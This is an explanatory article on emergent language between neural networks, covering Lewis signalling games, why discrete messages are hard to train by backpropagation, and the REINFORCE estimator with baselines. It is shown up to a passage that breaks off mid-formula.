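# Emergent language between neural networks: why discrete messages are hard to learn

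## Signalling games between neural networks, and why researchers study them

Emergent communication is a branch of machine learning in which artificial agents develop their own code because a shared task requires one. The agents are usually neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Brandizzi (2023), in *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, defines the field as learning to communicate by interacting with other agents on collaborative tasks. In the most common experiment, one network, the sender, observes something hidden from a second network, the receiver. The sender transmits a message, the receiver acts on it, and both score well only if the action fits what the sender saw. The symbols have no meaning at the start, and any meaning they acquire comes from repeated play.

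### Lewis's signalling game

The game grew out of a puzzle in philosophy. Most people would grant that only convention ties the word "cow" to cows. But the first conventions of language cannot have begun as agreements, since people would have needed a language to make them. Bertrand Russell, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), mocked the idea of "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" settling on names for the cow and the wolf. W. V. Quine and Morton White doubted that language rests on convention at all.

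David Lewis argued in *Convention* (1969) that a convention requires a coordination problem but not an agreement. In a coordination problem, each person's best choice depends on what the others choose, and more than one combination of choices would serve everybody. In one of his examples, the telephone system in Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents developed the habit that the original caller rang back while the other person waited. The opposite habit would have worked almost as well, but this one persisted because everyone expected it.

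Signalling is a coordination problem between one party who has information and another who must act on it. Lewis illustrated it with Paul Revere's arrangement with the custodian of the Old North Church in Boston, an example retold in the NetLogo Models Library's *Signaling Game*. The custodian would hang two lanterns if the British came by sea, one if they came by land, and none if they stayed put. Revere and the custodian could agree on this code beforehand, but the problem is harder when the two parties cannot talk first and must arrive at a code by trial and error.

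*Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) defines the signalling game precisely. Nature picks one of N states, each with nonzero probability. The sender observes the state and sends one of N signals. The receiver observes only the signal and chooses one of N acts. Each state has exactly one correct act, and both players get 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise. A sender's strategy is a function from states to signals, and a receiver's is a function from signals to acts. Lewis calls a pair of strategies a signalling system if it always leads the receiver to the correct act.

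With three states there are 27 possible sender strategies and 27 receiver strategies, so 729 pairs. Only six of those pairs are signalling systems. All six give the players the same payoff and differ only in which message goes with which state, so the meanings are conventional. Some of the other pairs are stable even though they fail to distinguish every state. In these pooling equilibria, the sender uses the same message for different states, and neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

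### Reconstruction and discrimination

Experiments with neural networks keep Lewis's structure but replace the lookup tables with networks. Most use one of two versions, and researchers often call both referential games.

In a reconstruction game, the receiver must rebuild what the sender saw. This setup is closer to Lewis's game. *Reasoning in Reference Games* links the two by making the receiver's possible acts the states themselves and giving both players a payoff of 1 when the receiver's interpretation equals the true state. In the version presented in *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (Rita, Michel and colleagues, 2024), the sender sees an object with a shape, a colour and a style, and the receiver has to predict each attribute from the message.

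*EGG* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019), a software toolkit for building such games, includes an example that uses pictures of handwritten digits. The sender sees a digit and sends at most two symbols from a vocabulary of ten, and the receiver must reproduce the picture from the message. After training, the researchers gave the receiver all 100 two-symbol combinations. The first symbol tended to determine which digit appeared. The second symbol changed the style after some first symbols, most visibly the tilt of a 1, and had no effect after others.

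In a discrimination game, the receiver sees several candidates and must pick out the target from the others, called distractors. Nobody has to define attributes in advance, so the game works with ordinary photographs. However, the message only has to distinguish the target from the distractors shown, and the networks get no reward for conveying more. The number and choice of distractors therefore strongly affect what kind of code the networks are likely to develop.

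### One round of play

Take a discrimination game with two photographs, a cat and a car, where the car is the target.

The sender's perception layers first turn the photograph into a list of numbers. These layers are usually a convolutional network, which scans an image for small patterns such as edges and combines them into larger ones. The final layer then produces one score for each symbol in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If the vocabulary has three symbols with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The sender draws its symbol at random with these probabilities, because if it always picked the symbol with the highest score, it would get no feedback on whether another one worked better.

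To produce a message of several symbols, the sender uses a network with a memory, typically a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one element at a time. It draws a symbol, feeds that symbol back in, computes new probabilities and draws the next one. The message ends when the sender draws a special stop symbol or reaches the maximum length. A vocabulary of |V| symbols allows |V|^L possible messages of exactly L symbols.

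The receiver gets only the symbol's identity from the sender. It looks up a list of numbers it has learned for that symbol, computes another list for each photograph, and measures how well the symbol's list matches each photograph's. A second softmax turns the two match scores into probabilities of choosing the cat and the car.

The last step is to compute the loss, a number that is larger the worse the round went. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the receiver gave to the target. If the receiver gave the car a probability of 0.8, the loss is about 0.22. If it was only guessing and gave the car 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. Other experiments use a cruder score, 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. In a reconstruction game, the loss measures the error in each attribute or pixel. In all of these cases, the sender and receiver share the result, so neither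 can do well at the other's expense.

### Weights, gradients and estimates

A network's adjustable numbers are called weights. A layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple curved function. A deep network stacks many such layers. Training changes the weights to reduce the average loss over many rounds.

The usual method is gradient descent. The gradient is a list that gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each training step moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

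new weights = old weights − η × gradient

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With a single weight w and a loss of (w − 3)², the gradient is 2(w − 3). At w = 5 the loss is 4 and the gradient is 4. A learning rate of 0.1 moves w to 4.6, and the loss drops to 2.56. Repeating the step brings w towards 3, where the loss is zero.

A real network may have millions of weights, and testing each one separately would take far too long. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward sweep using the chain rule. Suppose one weight u turns an input x into y = u·x, and a second weight v turns y into z = v·y. The effect of u on the loss is then the product of three slopes: the loss with respect to z, z with respect to y (which is v), and y with respect to u (which is x). Because backpropagation multiplies these slopes together, starting from the loss, it needs a usable slope at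 every step.

In a signalling game the quantity to reduce is an average over two sources of chance, the inputs that the environment supplies and the messages that the sender draws:

expected loss = average over inputs x, and over messages m drawn from p(m | x), of loss(x, m)

Here p(m | x) is the probability that the sender sends m after seeing x. There are usually too many inputs and messages to compute this average in full, so training relies on samples. A gradient estimator is a rule for approximating the gradient from random samples. Its bias is the difference between its average estimate and the true gradient, and its variance is how widely single estimates scatter around that average.

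### Two motives

Researchers often give two reasons for running these games. Kharitonov and colleagues cite the hypothesis that genuine AI must be able to interact through a human-like language, and add that the simulations might help explain how human language evolved.

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) give the practical motive for studying signalling games in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*. They argue that exposure to large amounts of text is a passive way to learn. It teaches which words tend to follow which, but not the functional side of language, in which people "use words to coordinate with others and make things happen". In their view, an agent should learn language by needing it, first with other agents and eventually with people. They considered involving a human from the beginning but thought this would scale poorly, because a person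 would have to take part at every step, whereas two networks can play each other continuously.

In their 2020 survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni argued that an agent cannot learn to interact merely by absorbing data, even records of interactions. They also called AI that fully cooperates with humans a "science-fiction dream", a description that has dated badly. The contrast between imitation and interaction has blurred too. Rita and colleagues note that developers now train large dialogue systems first to imitate human text and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Brandizzi nonetheless repeated the older argument in 2023, holding that a model trained to predict the next word may miss the purposes for which people use words.

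The scientific motive for studying signalling games is the shortage of evidence about how language evolved. Spoken words leave no fossils, and Rita and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the subject to the missing record of how hominids communicated at the intermediate stages. New languages do sometimes appear today, and in *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling*, Spike, Stadler and colleagues (2016) give Nicaraguan Sign Language and Al-Sayyid Bedouin Sign Language as examples of communication systems that arose without central direction. But their first users already had modern human minds, so these languages cannot reveal much about the earlier steps. Laboratory experiments, in which volunteers invent codes, have the same limit, and they cannot cover large populations or many generations.

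In a simulation, the researcher builds agents, adds one pressure at a time (such as limited memory, a penalty for long messages, or a regular supply of new learners), and observes which features of human language follow. This counts as evidence only if the researcher hasn't built those features in. Rita and colleagues therefore recommend rewarding agents only for communicative success, not directly for grammatical structure.

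The two motives sometimes require different experiments. A researcher who wants a machine that talks with people has good reason to push the code towards English by whatever means work, but doing so would spoil an experiment meant to explain why languages have the structure they do.

### Why the messages are discrete

Most studies in this field use a discrete channel, which carries only symbols from a finite vocabulary, even though Lewis's game doesn't rule out messages made of real numbers. Two networks can exchange long lists of real numbers, and they would be much easier to train that way.

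The most obvious reason to use discrete messages is that they resemble human language. Words are separate items, and no utterance halfway between "cat" and "car" means something halfway between a cat and a car. Lazaridou and Baroni describe natural language as universally discrete, and they connect this to a second reason, which is that discrete messages help keep the agents separate. If two networks are linked by a list of real numbers, the list works just like another layer inside a single large network, and each agent in effect has access to the other's internal states. People have no such access to one another. When the messages are discrete and the task reward is the only feedback, each agent has to treat its partner as part of the outside world.

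Symbols are also useful in practice because experimenters can attach human words to them. An experimenter can tie symbol 17 to "dolphin" and show the result to a person, which is hard to do with a list of fifty decimals. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, add that when messages are strings of symbols, researchers can train the sender to make them resemble English text.

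Discrete and real-valued messages also differ greatly in capacity. One symbol from a vocabulary of 100 carries at most about 6.6 bits, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. Havrylov and Titov allow up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000, or about 186 bits. A list of fifty 32-bit real numbers can hold 1,600. Havrylov and Titov object to real-valued messages partly because the sender can fit in far more information than a discrete message would hold, which is unrealistic if the goal is communication in natural language. Links between physical devices also have limited bandwidth, and short strings of symbols use little of it.

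The last reason is that researchers expect limits on the messages to produce a structured code. A code is compositional when the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they are combined, as "red square" follows from "red" and "square". Suppose the sender must describe 100 objects, in ten colours and ten shapes. With a vocabulary of 100 symbols and one symbol per message, it can give each object an arbitrary name, and the code has no internal structure. With ten symbols and two positions, it has to reuse symbols across messages, for example by letting the first position stand for colour and the second for shape. Rita and colleagues state the general principle that a smaller vocabulary and shorter messages demand better compression and hence a more structured code.

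A narrow channel makes a compositional code possible and useful, but it cannot select one without some other influence, such as a learner that finds regular codes easier to acquire. The 100 two-symbol messages can be paired one to one with the 100 objects in about 10^158 ways, and every pairing wins the game. Only about 2.6 × 10^13 of these pairings use one position for colour and the other for shape. An experiment by Kottur and colleagues (2017), which Lazaridou and Baroni review, is consistent with this. The agents exchanged information about the attributes of objects, and the intuitive code, with one symbol for each value, appeared only when the researchers both cut the number of symbols sharply and removed one agent's memory.

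### From hand-built agents to deep networks

Simulated agents were inventing codes well before deep learning. In a 1998 study by John Batali, which Lazaridou and Baroni describe, small recurrent networks passed each other strings of characters. The sender received a row of ones and zeros representing a simple phrase such as "you smile", and the receiver had to recover it. The study tested whether the strings would come to mirror the grammatical structure of the phrases, and they did. Luc Steels put robots in front of shared scenes and let them negotiate names. Spike and colleagues review this work along with models from game theory and cognitive science, and they treat Lewis's game as the standard problem in the emergence of learned signalling. In most of these simulations, the researchers designed much of the agent by hand and supplied the meanings in advance.

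Deep networks removed some of that built-in structure. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) dates their first use in discrete communication to 2016 and 2017. *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016), one of the first attempts, showed in pilot experiments that two agents could learn to succeed at the game with a code that need not match the meanings found in natural language.

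The full study by Lazaridou and colleagues followed at the end of that year and became the model for many later studies. It used 463 everyday concepts, such as cat, apple and car, with 100 photographs of each. In every round, the sender and the receiver were given two photographs of different concepts, with the target marked only for the sender. The sender sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100, and the receiver chose a photograph. Both received a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 otherwise. The networks shared no weights and received no other guidance.

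The networks learned quickly, and after 50,000 training games they succeeded in 99 to 100 per cent of test rounds. The number of symbols they used depended on the sender's architecture. A generic sender used just two, even with 100 available. A sender whose first layers compared the two photographs feature by feature used 38 or 58 of the 100, depending on the image features it received. To test whether the symbols resembled words, the researchers grouped objects by the symbol they most often triggered and compared the groups with 20 human categories, such as mammals and weapons. With the second sender, up to 46 per cent of objects belonged to the most common category in their group, 27 percentage points above chance, so the symbols had some structure but were far from a vocabulary of nouns.

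The two-symbol code worked because the sender could see both photographs and the receiver needed only one bit to choose between them. The symbols could mark any contrast between the photographs that both networks could detect. Lazaridou and colleagues tried to block such shortcuts by showing the sender and the receiver different photographs of the same concepts, for example a Chihuahua for one and a Boston terrier for the other. The networks still coordinated, and their symbols followed the human categories slightly more closely than before.

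They also tested the practical motive directly. The sender now alternated between playing the game and learning the conventional English names of 100 kinds of object, so that each symbol had a word attached. The researchers then ran the game on a new collection of photographs. They took 298 pairs on which the networks had succeeded and asked people to choose the picture that best fitted the sender's word. People chose correctly in 68 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent by guessing. The margin was modest, but the test was hard, because the human descriptions of the pictures included any of the 100 words in only 8 per cent of the pairs. The sender therefore often had to use the word for something related. For example, it used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people who saw that pair chose the right picture.

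Havrylov and Titov made the game harder the following year. Their sender saw only the target, so it could no longer take the shortcut of contrasting two pictures, and their receiver had to find the target among 127 distractors. Messages were strings of symbols instead of single symbols. The longest had 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000, which gave the sender about 10^56 possible messages, and no training procedure could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

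## Where backpropagation stops

In the discrimination game with the cat and the car, backpropagation starts at the receiver's loss and works backward through the receiver. The loss changes smoothly with the probability that the receiver gave to the car, the probability changes smoothly with the match scores, and the match scores change smoothly with the list of numbers that the receiver has learned for the symbol. The calculation fails at the next step, which needs the slope of the symbol with respect to the sender's scores. This problem is as old as the field, and *VQEL* (2025), a study of agents that first develop a code through self-play, still lists it as a primary challenge.

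### Steps and random draws

Suppose the sender always sends the symbol with the highest score, and its three scores are 2, 1 and 0. Raising the second score to 1.5, or even 1.99, doesn't change the message. Once it passes 2, the message switches from the first symbol to the second. The message is therefore a step function of the scores, flat almost everywhere with a jump where the top two scores tie.

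Niculae, Corro and colleagues (2023) reduce the problem to a single binary choice in *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks*. A network computes a score s and outputs 1 if s is positive and 0 if it is negative. The derivative of the output with respect to s is zero everywhere except at s = 0, where it is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by this derivative on its way back to the sender, so every weight in the sender gets a gradient of zero, however badly the round went.

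Drawing the symbol at random does not help. The sender generates a random number between 0 and 1. With the softmax probabilities for these scores, 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, it sends the first symbol if the number is below 0.67, the second if it lies between 0.67 and 0.91, and the third otherwise. If the number is 0.5, lowering the first symbol's probability from 0.67 to 0.66 does not change the message. For any given number, the message is again a step function. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives general rules for networks that contain random steps and describes the path from the weights to the loss as "blocked" at such a step.

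Randomness alone would not block backpropagation. Suppose a sender transmits a real number drawn from a bell curve. It can draw from a standard bell curve centred on zero and add its own mean, so raising the mean by 0.01 raises the message by exactly 0.01. The slope is 1, and backpropagation can continue into the sender. As Correia, Niculae and colleagues (2020) point out in *Efficient Marginalization of Discrete and Structured Latent Variables via Sparsity*, a similar construction for a discrete symbol always needs a step function, which brings back the zero slope.

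Longer messages contain several such breaks, because the influence of an early symbol on the later ones also runs through a draw.

### Why only the sender is hard to train

Havrylov and Titov call the receiver relatively easy to train and the sender the real challenge. The reason lies in where each network's weights appear in the expected loss. For a given input x, that loss is

expected loss = sum over all messages m of p(m | x) × loss(x, m)

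The receiver's weights affect only the second factor, the loss. Differentiating with respect to them gives a sum over messages of p(m | x) times the slope of the loss, which is an average over the messages the sender sends. One sampled message therefore gives an estimate that is right on average. Ordinary backpropagation can compute this estimate because the message is just another input to the receiver, like the photographs.

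The sender's weights affect only the first factor, p(m | x). Differentiating with respect to them gives a sum over messages of loss(x, m) times the slope of p(m | x). Some of these slopes are negative, and they add up to zero, because one message can become likelier only if others become less likely. The slopes are therefore not probabilities from which messages can be drawn, so sampling cannot estimate the sum directly as an average.

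If the sender sends the first symbol and the receiver gives the car a probability of 0.8, the receiver can calculate how to change its weights so that the same symbol would produce 0.81. But the sender gets only a loss of 0.22 for the symbol it sent, which doesn't show whether another symbol would have done better.

### The average is smooth

Although each message jumps, the expected loss does not. Suppose the receiver would give the car a probability of 0.8 after the first symbol, 0.5 after the second and 0.2 after the third. The expected loss is then about 0.46. For a softmax sender, the slope of the expected loss with respect to a symbol's score works out as the symbol's probability times the difference between its loss and the expected loss:

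| Symbol | Probability | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.67 | 0.22 | −0.16 |
| Second | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Third | 0.09 | 1.61 | 0.10 |

Gradient descent therefore raises the first score and lowers the other two. Consistent with the table, a direct calculation shows that raising the first score from 2 to 2.1 lowers the expected loss from 0.463 to 0.447.

The sender therefore has a true gradient. Schulman and colleagues show that a gradient exists if the probability of each message is a differentiable function of the sender's weights, which the softmax guarantees. Whatever happens after the message is drawn can be discontinuous, so the gradient exists even if the score is just 1 for success and 0 for failure.

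### The cost of an exact gradient

Filling in the table requires the loss for every symbol, including those the sender did not send, so the receiver has to run once for each possible message. This is trivial with three symbols and still feasible with a few hundred.

Correia and colleagues computed the exact gradient by enumerating all 256 possible messages in a discrimination game with 16 pictures and one-symbol messages. They also trained the agents with six estimators that rely on samples. With the exact gradient, the receiver found the right picture in 93.4 per cent of test rounds, averaged over ten runs. The best sampled method reached 55.4 per cent, and guessing would have given 6.25 per cent. The result shows that the agents could learn a good code in this game, so the gap must come largely from the quality of the gradient. It doesn't show that enumeration is better for the same amount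 of computation. All methods made the same number of passes through the data, but the exact method ran the receiver 256 times per example, while the others ran it once or twice.

The researchers then reduced the computation by replacing the softmax, which gives every symbol a nonzero probability, with sparsemax. Sparsemax picks the probabilities closest to the scores and can make some of them exactly zero. For scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, the softmax gives about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, whereas sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A symbol with zero probability contributes nothing to the sum, so the receiver need not process it. Success stayed at 93.4 per cent with an average of about three receiver runs per example. Early in training, before the sender had learned to favour particular symbols, the receiver still had to process most of the vocabulary, but the number fell quickly.

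Neither version works for long messages. With Havrylov and Titov's 10^56 possible messages, computing a single exact gradient would take more than 10^29 times the age of the universe at a billion receiver runs per second. Even two-symbol messages from their vocabulary of 10,000 would require 100 million runs. Sparsemax does not solve this, because it requires a score for every message before it can discard any. Correia and colleagues developed variants for large sets of combinations and tested them by compressing pictures into strings of 32 or 128 bits. In that task the network scores each bit separately, so an algorithm can find the highest-scoring strings without listing them all. The same method does not work when each symbol the sender chooses depends on all the earlier ones.

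### A one-bit example

Niculae and colleagues recommend programming the exact sum even when it is too expensive for the real task, because it provides something to test other methods against. The smallest useful test has a sender with one weight, θ, and two possible messages. It sends the bit b = 1 with probability

p = sigmoid(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

and b = 0 otherwise. The sigmoid turns any number into a probability, with θ = 0 giving 0.5. There is no input, and a formula takes the place of the receiver:

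loss = (b − 0.45)²

Tucker, Mnih and colleagues (2017), in *REBAR*, used this problem to compare gradient estimators. Sending 1 costs 0.55² = 0.3025 and sending 0 costs 0.45² = 0.2025, so

expected loss = 0.3025p + 0.2025(1 − p) = 0.2025 + 0.1p

The slope with respect to p is 0.1, and the slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p). The chain rule gives the true gradient:

gradient = 0.1 × p(1 − p)

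This gradient equals 0.025 at p = 0.5 and 0.016 at p = 0.2. It is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so gradient descent always lowers θ. The best policy is p = 0, where the sender always sends 0 and the loss is 0.2025. No finite θ gives p = 0, and progress slows as p approaches 0. With a learning rate of 1, gradient descent with the exact gradient takes about 65 steps to lower p from 0.5 to 0.2.

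The example also shows what backpropagation misses. Suppose the computer sets b = 1 whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below p, and p rises from 0.50 to 0.51. The bit changes only if the random number lies between 0.50 and 0.51, which happens in 1 draw out of 100. In that draw, the bit flips from 0 to 1 and the loss jumps by 0.1. The average loss therefore rises by 0.001, which is a slope of 0.1. But backpropagation averages the slopes of the individual draws, which are all zero, so it misses the rare jumps that account for p's entire effect on the loss.

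This test is small but demanding for two reasons. The losses for the two bits differ by only 0.1, which is small compared with the losses themselves, so a noisy estimator can easily miss the difference. And if the sender could transmit fractions, it would choose 0.45 and have zero loss, so a method that treats the bit as a fraction during training may push the sender toward a value it cannot send.

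### Three ways to train the pair

Rita and colleagues distinguish three ways researchers train the two agents, based on the learning method each agent uses. The choice also determines how much information passes between the agents besides the message.

The most general arrangement trains both agents with reinforcement learning. The sender samples a message, the receiver samples an action, and each adjusts its own weights according to the reward. Kharitonov and colleagues note that this works even when the loss is not differentiable. The agents need to share only the symbols and a score. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) follows this design, giving each agent its own weights and its own optimiser, the program that updates them. Rita and colleagues consider the arrangement realistic but hard to optimise. One reason is that the receiver learns little from a failure. If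 it chooses from 16 pictures and scores 0, it can rule out only the picture it chose, which leaves 15 others.

The second arrangement, called the hybrid estimator, keeps reinforcement learning for the sender but trains the receiver by backpropagation. It follows from the rules of Schulman and colleagues, which allow exact slopes wherever the path is smooth and a sampling formula at the random step. Kharitonov and colleagues add that the loss and the receiver must be differentiable and that the receiver must not make random choices of its own. Training the receiver this way requires giving it the right answer after each round. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, reveal the target to the receiver after a failure, much as a person might point to the object they meant. Their sender's reward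 is 1 or 0, and its weights do not change after a failed round.

Some hybrid designs give the sender more than that. In *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026), the sender's reward is the negative of the receiver's loss. With two photographs, the receiver would pick the car whether it gave it a probability of 0.8 or 0.51, but the reward would be −0.22 in the first case and −0.67 in the second. The sender therefore gets a measure of the receiver's confidence, which the choice alone would not provide. This also means the agents are not quite as separate as their use of symbols suggests.

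In the third arrangement, backpropagation trains both agents as one network. During training, researchers either replace the discrete symbol with an approximation that has a usable slope, or keep the symbol and treat it as if it had one on the backward pass. *CtD* (2026) uses methods of this kind and omits reinforcement learning, citing Havrylov and Titov's weaker results with it. The approximation usually biases the gradient, but some schemes avoid this. For example, *Learning what to say and how precisely* (2025) has the sender and receiver share random numbers.

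Even if the gradient is biased, the sender now learns from error signals passed back through the receiver's network. With a vocabulary of 10,000 symbols, the signal can contain 10,000 slopes for each position in the message, one for each possible symbol, while reinforcement learning supplies a single score for the whole round. Rita and colleagues object that the error passes between the agents "as if they were mentally connected", and *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025) raises the same objection, describing human communication as "discrete and undifferentiable". Havrylov and Titov argue that the researcher has full access to both networks, so a method that treats the receiver as an unknown part of the environment wastes available information. Their argument is sound for building a machine that communicates well, since the shared gradient is needed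 only during training. It is much weaker for simulating how language began, because early speakers had to learn from what their listeners did.

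## The score-function estimator and its variance

The sender's gradient is the sum over all messages of loss(x, m) times the slope of p(m | x). Sampling cannot estimate this sum directly, but writing the slope of p(m | x) as p(m | x) times the slope of log p(m | x) turns it into an average over the messages the sender sends. The result is the score-function estimator. Williams (1992) named it REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, and most researchers in the field still use that name.

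### From a sum to an average

The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the function divided by its value:

slope of log p(m | x) = slope of p(m | x) / p(m | x)

The slope of p(m | x) is therefore p(m | x) times the slope of log p(m | x). Putting this into the sum gives

gradient = sum over all messages m of p(m | x) × loss(x, m) × slope of log p(m | x)

Each term now carries the probability of its message, so the sum is an average over messages that the sender draws. One round of play supplies one estimate:

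estimate = loss(x, m) × slope of log p(m | x)

Statisticians call the second factor the score. The estimator is unbiased because its average over messages, weighted by their probabilities, equals the sum above.

The proof assumes that the slope of a sum equals the sum of the slopes. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) gives an example in which the corresponding step fails. The loss is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and θ. The average loss is θ/2, so the true slope is 1/2, but the estimator gives −1/2 on average because changing θ changes which numbers can occur. A softmax sender avoids the problem because it has a finite set of messages and gives each one a nonzero probability whatever its weights.

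The formula needs the value of the loss but not its gradient, so the receiver could be another network, a person or a machine whose workings are unknown. *Backpropagation through the Void* (Grathwohl, Choi and colleagues, 2017) treats the same property as a weakness, because the estimator uses the final outcome but no information about how the loss depends on the message.

### One bit, two possible estimates

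In the one-bit example, where the loss is (b − 0.45)², the score works out as b − p. At p = 0.5 it is 0.5 if the sender sends 1 and −0.5 if it sends 0, so only two estimates are possible:

| Bit sent | Loss | Score | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3025 | 0.5 | 0.151 |
| 0 | 0.2025 | −0.5 | −0.101 |

Their mean is 0.025, which matches the exact gradient, but neither estimate is close to it and one has the wrong sign. The standard deviation is 0.126, about five times the gradient. Averaging n samples divides the standard deviation by the square root of n, so the sender needs about 25 samples to bring it down to the size of the gradient. Even then, the average has the wrong sign roughly one time in six.

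At a learning rate of 1, the exact gradient takes about 65 steps to move p from 0.5 to 0.2, a change of 1.39 in θ. If each step uses a single sample, the noise over 65 steps adds up to a typical deviation of about 1, so some runs would reach p = 0.2 early and others would hardly move. A learning rate of 0.1 takes ten times as many steps and cuts the deviation to about 0.3. The sender can reduce the noise by taking more, smaller steps, but the number of samples it needs rises steeply as the two losses get closer. Grathwohl and colleagues used a harder version of the problem, with 0.499 in place of 0.45. The losses then differ by only 0.002, and the sender needs about 62,500 samples to bring the noise down to the size of the gradient.

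### Subtracting a baseline

Most of this noise comes from the part of the loss that both bits share. Either bit costs at least 0.2025, which says nothing about which is better, yet the estimator multiplies that amount by a score that is positive half the time and negative the other half. The usual remedy is to subtract a number, the baseline, before multiplying:

estimate = (loss − baseline) × score

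Subtracting a baseline adds no bias because the average score is zero. The average is the sum over messages of p(m | x) times the slope of log p(m | x), which equals the sum of the slopes of p(m | x). Since the probabilities always total 1, their slopes sum to 0. The baseline must not depend on the message the sender has just drawn, or it could not be taken outside the sum.

At p = 0.5 the mean loss is 0.2525. With that as the baseline, sending 1 gives a gradient estimate of 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and sending 0 gives −0.05 × −0.5 = 0.025. Both estimates equal the true gradient, so the variance is zero.

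As a baseline, the mean loss removes all the variance only at p = 0.5. At p = 0.2 the mean loss is 0.2225, and subtracting it gives the two estimates 0.064 and 0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.024. This is far below the 0.113 without a baseline, but a baseline of 0.2825 would remove all the variance. Williams noted that the variance-minimising baseline generally differs from the mean and is harder to estimate, and that simulations by Dayan had found only a slight gain in speed from using it.

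With three or more symbols, no single baseline can remove all the variance. Take the sender that describes the car with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The true slope for its first score is −0.16, and the possible estimates of that slope are:

| Symbol sent | Loss | Estimate, no baseline | Estimate, baseline 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.22 | 0.07 | −0.08 |
| Second | 0.69 | −0.46 | −0.15 |
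| Third | 1.61 | −1.07 | −0.76 |

The baseline cuts the standard deviation from 0.37 to 0.19, which is still larger than the slope. The second and third symbols have the same score for this weight, −0.67, but different losses, so they give different estimates of the slope. A baseline cannot remove this difference because it shifts all the losses by the same amount.

In the top row, the first symbol is the best one, but without a baseline its estimate is positive, so gradient descent would make it less likely after the sender used it. If training maximises a positive reward instead of minimising a positive loss, every symbol becomes more likely whenever the sender tries it. Williams described a learner with two outputs, both earning positive rewards. Without a baseline, the learner follows a random walk that is biased towards the better output but sometimes settles permanently on the worse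 one. With a baseline between the two rewards, every step makes the better output more likely.

This example lends some support to a dissenting view of baselines. *CoRPO* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, argues that baselines mainly control how aggressive the updates are, and cites theoretical work in which lower variance is neither necessary nor sufficient for convergence. In the random walk, the baseline helps by stopping the learner from committing to whatever it happened to try first. However, the theory covers only one family of methods, natural policy gradients, and the tables above show that the baseline also reduces variance.

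### Long messages and large vocabularies

The probability of a message is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, so its log-probability and its score are both sums over the symbols. The estimator multiplies the whole sum by a single loss, so every symbol gets the same credit or blame, whatever it contributed.

Suppose the sender transmits 14 independent bits, each with its own weight and p = 0.5, and the total loss is the sum of the same small loss for each bit. The true gradient for the first weight is still 0.025, but the estimator multiplies that bit's score by a total loss of about 3.5, which raises the standard deviation to 1.77. The sender would need about 5,000 samples, rather than 25, to reduce the noise to the size of the gradient. Subtracting the mean total loss reduces this to 13 samples. The remaining noise comes from the other 13 bits, because their losses still affect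 the total that multiplies the first bit's score.

Without a baseline, the variance in this example grows with the square of the length, as *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* also finds for a loss that is a sum of many terms. With the baseline, it grows roughly in proportion to the length, which Schulman and colleagues describe as common for the score-function estimator. Their rules also allow the gradient term for each random choice to leave out any part of the loss that the choice cannot influence. In a signalling game there is usually nothing to leave out, because the only loss arrives at the end and any symbol may have affected it. Williams reported that REINFORCE was very slow even when it succeeded, and especially slow on sequences, where it spreads credit or blame evenly over all the earlier steps.

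A large vocabulary causes a different difficulty, which is that the sender rarely tries the right message. Suppose that one message out of N earns a reward of 1, the rest earn 0, and the sender starts by choosing uniformly, with a separate score for each message. Without a baseline, the gradient estimate for the rewarded message's score is zero whenever the sender sends another message. It takes an average over N − 1 samples for the estimate's expected value to equal its standard deviation. That is 99 samples for one-symbol messages from a vocabulary of 100, and about 100 million for two-symbol messages from a vocabulary of 10,000.

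Real games are easier to learn than this. The receiver also learns, so almost any message can come to stand for the target, and the sender's weights affect many messages at once. But each sample still gives the loss for only one message, and the sender never tries most long messages.

### Better baselines

The most direct way to reduce the variance is to average over more rounds. Rita and colleagues recommend batches of 512 or 1,024 rounds per update for the discrimination game, which is larger than most supervised training uses. They also subtract a baseline equal to the average reward in the batch. This baseline depends on the message drawn in each round, because the average includes that round's reward. But for a batch of N rounds, this only shrinks the expected gradient by a fraction 1/N and doesn't change its direction.

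A moving average avoids even this small error, because it uses only earlier rounds. Williams gave the rule

new baseline = γ × latest loss + (1 − γ) × old baseline

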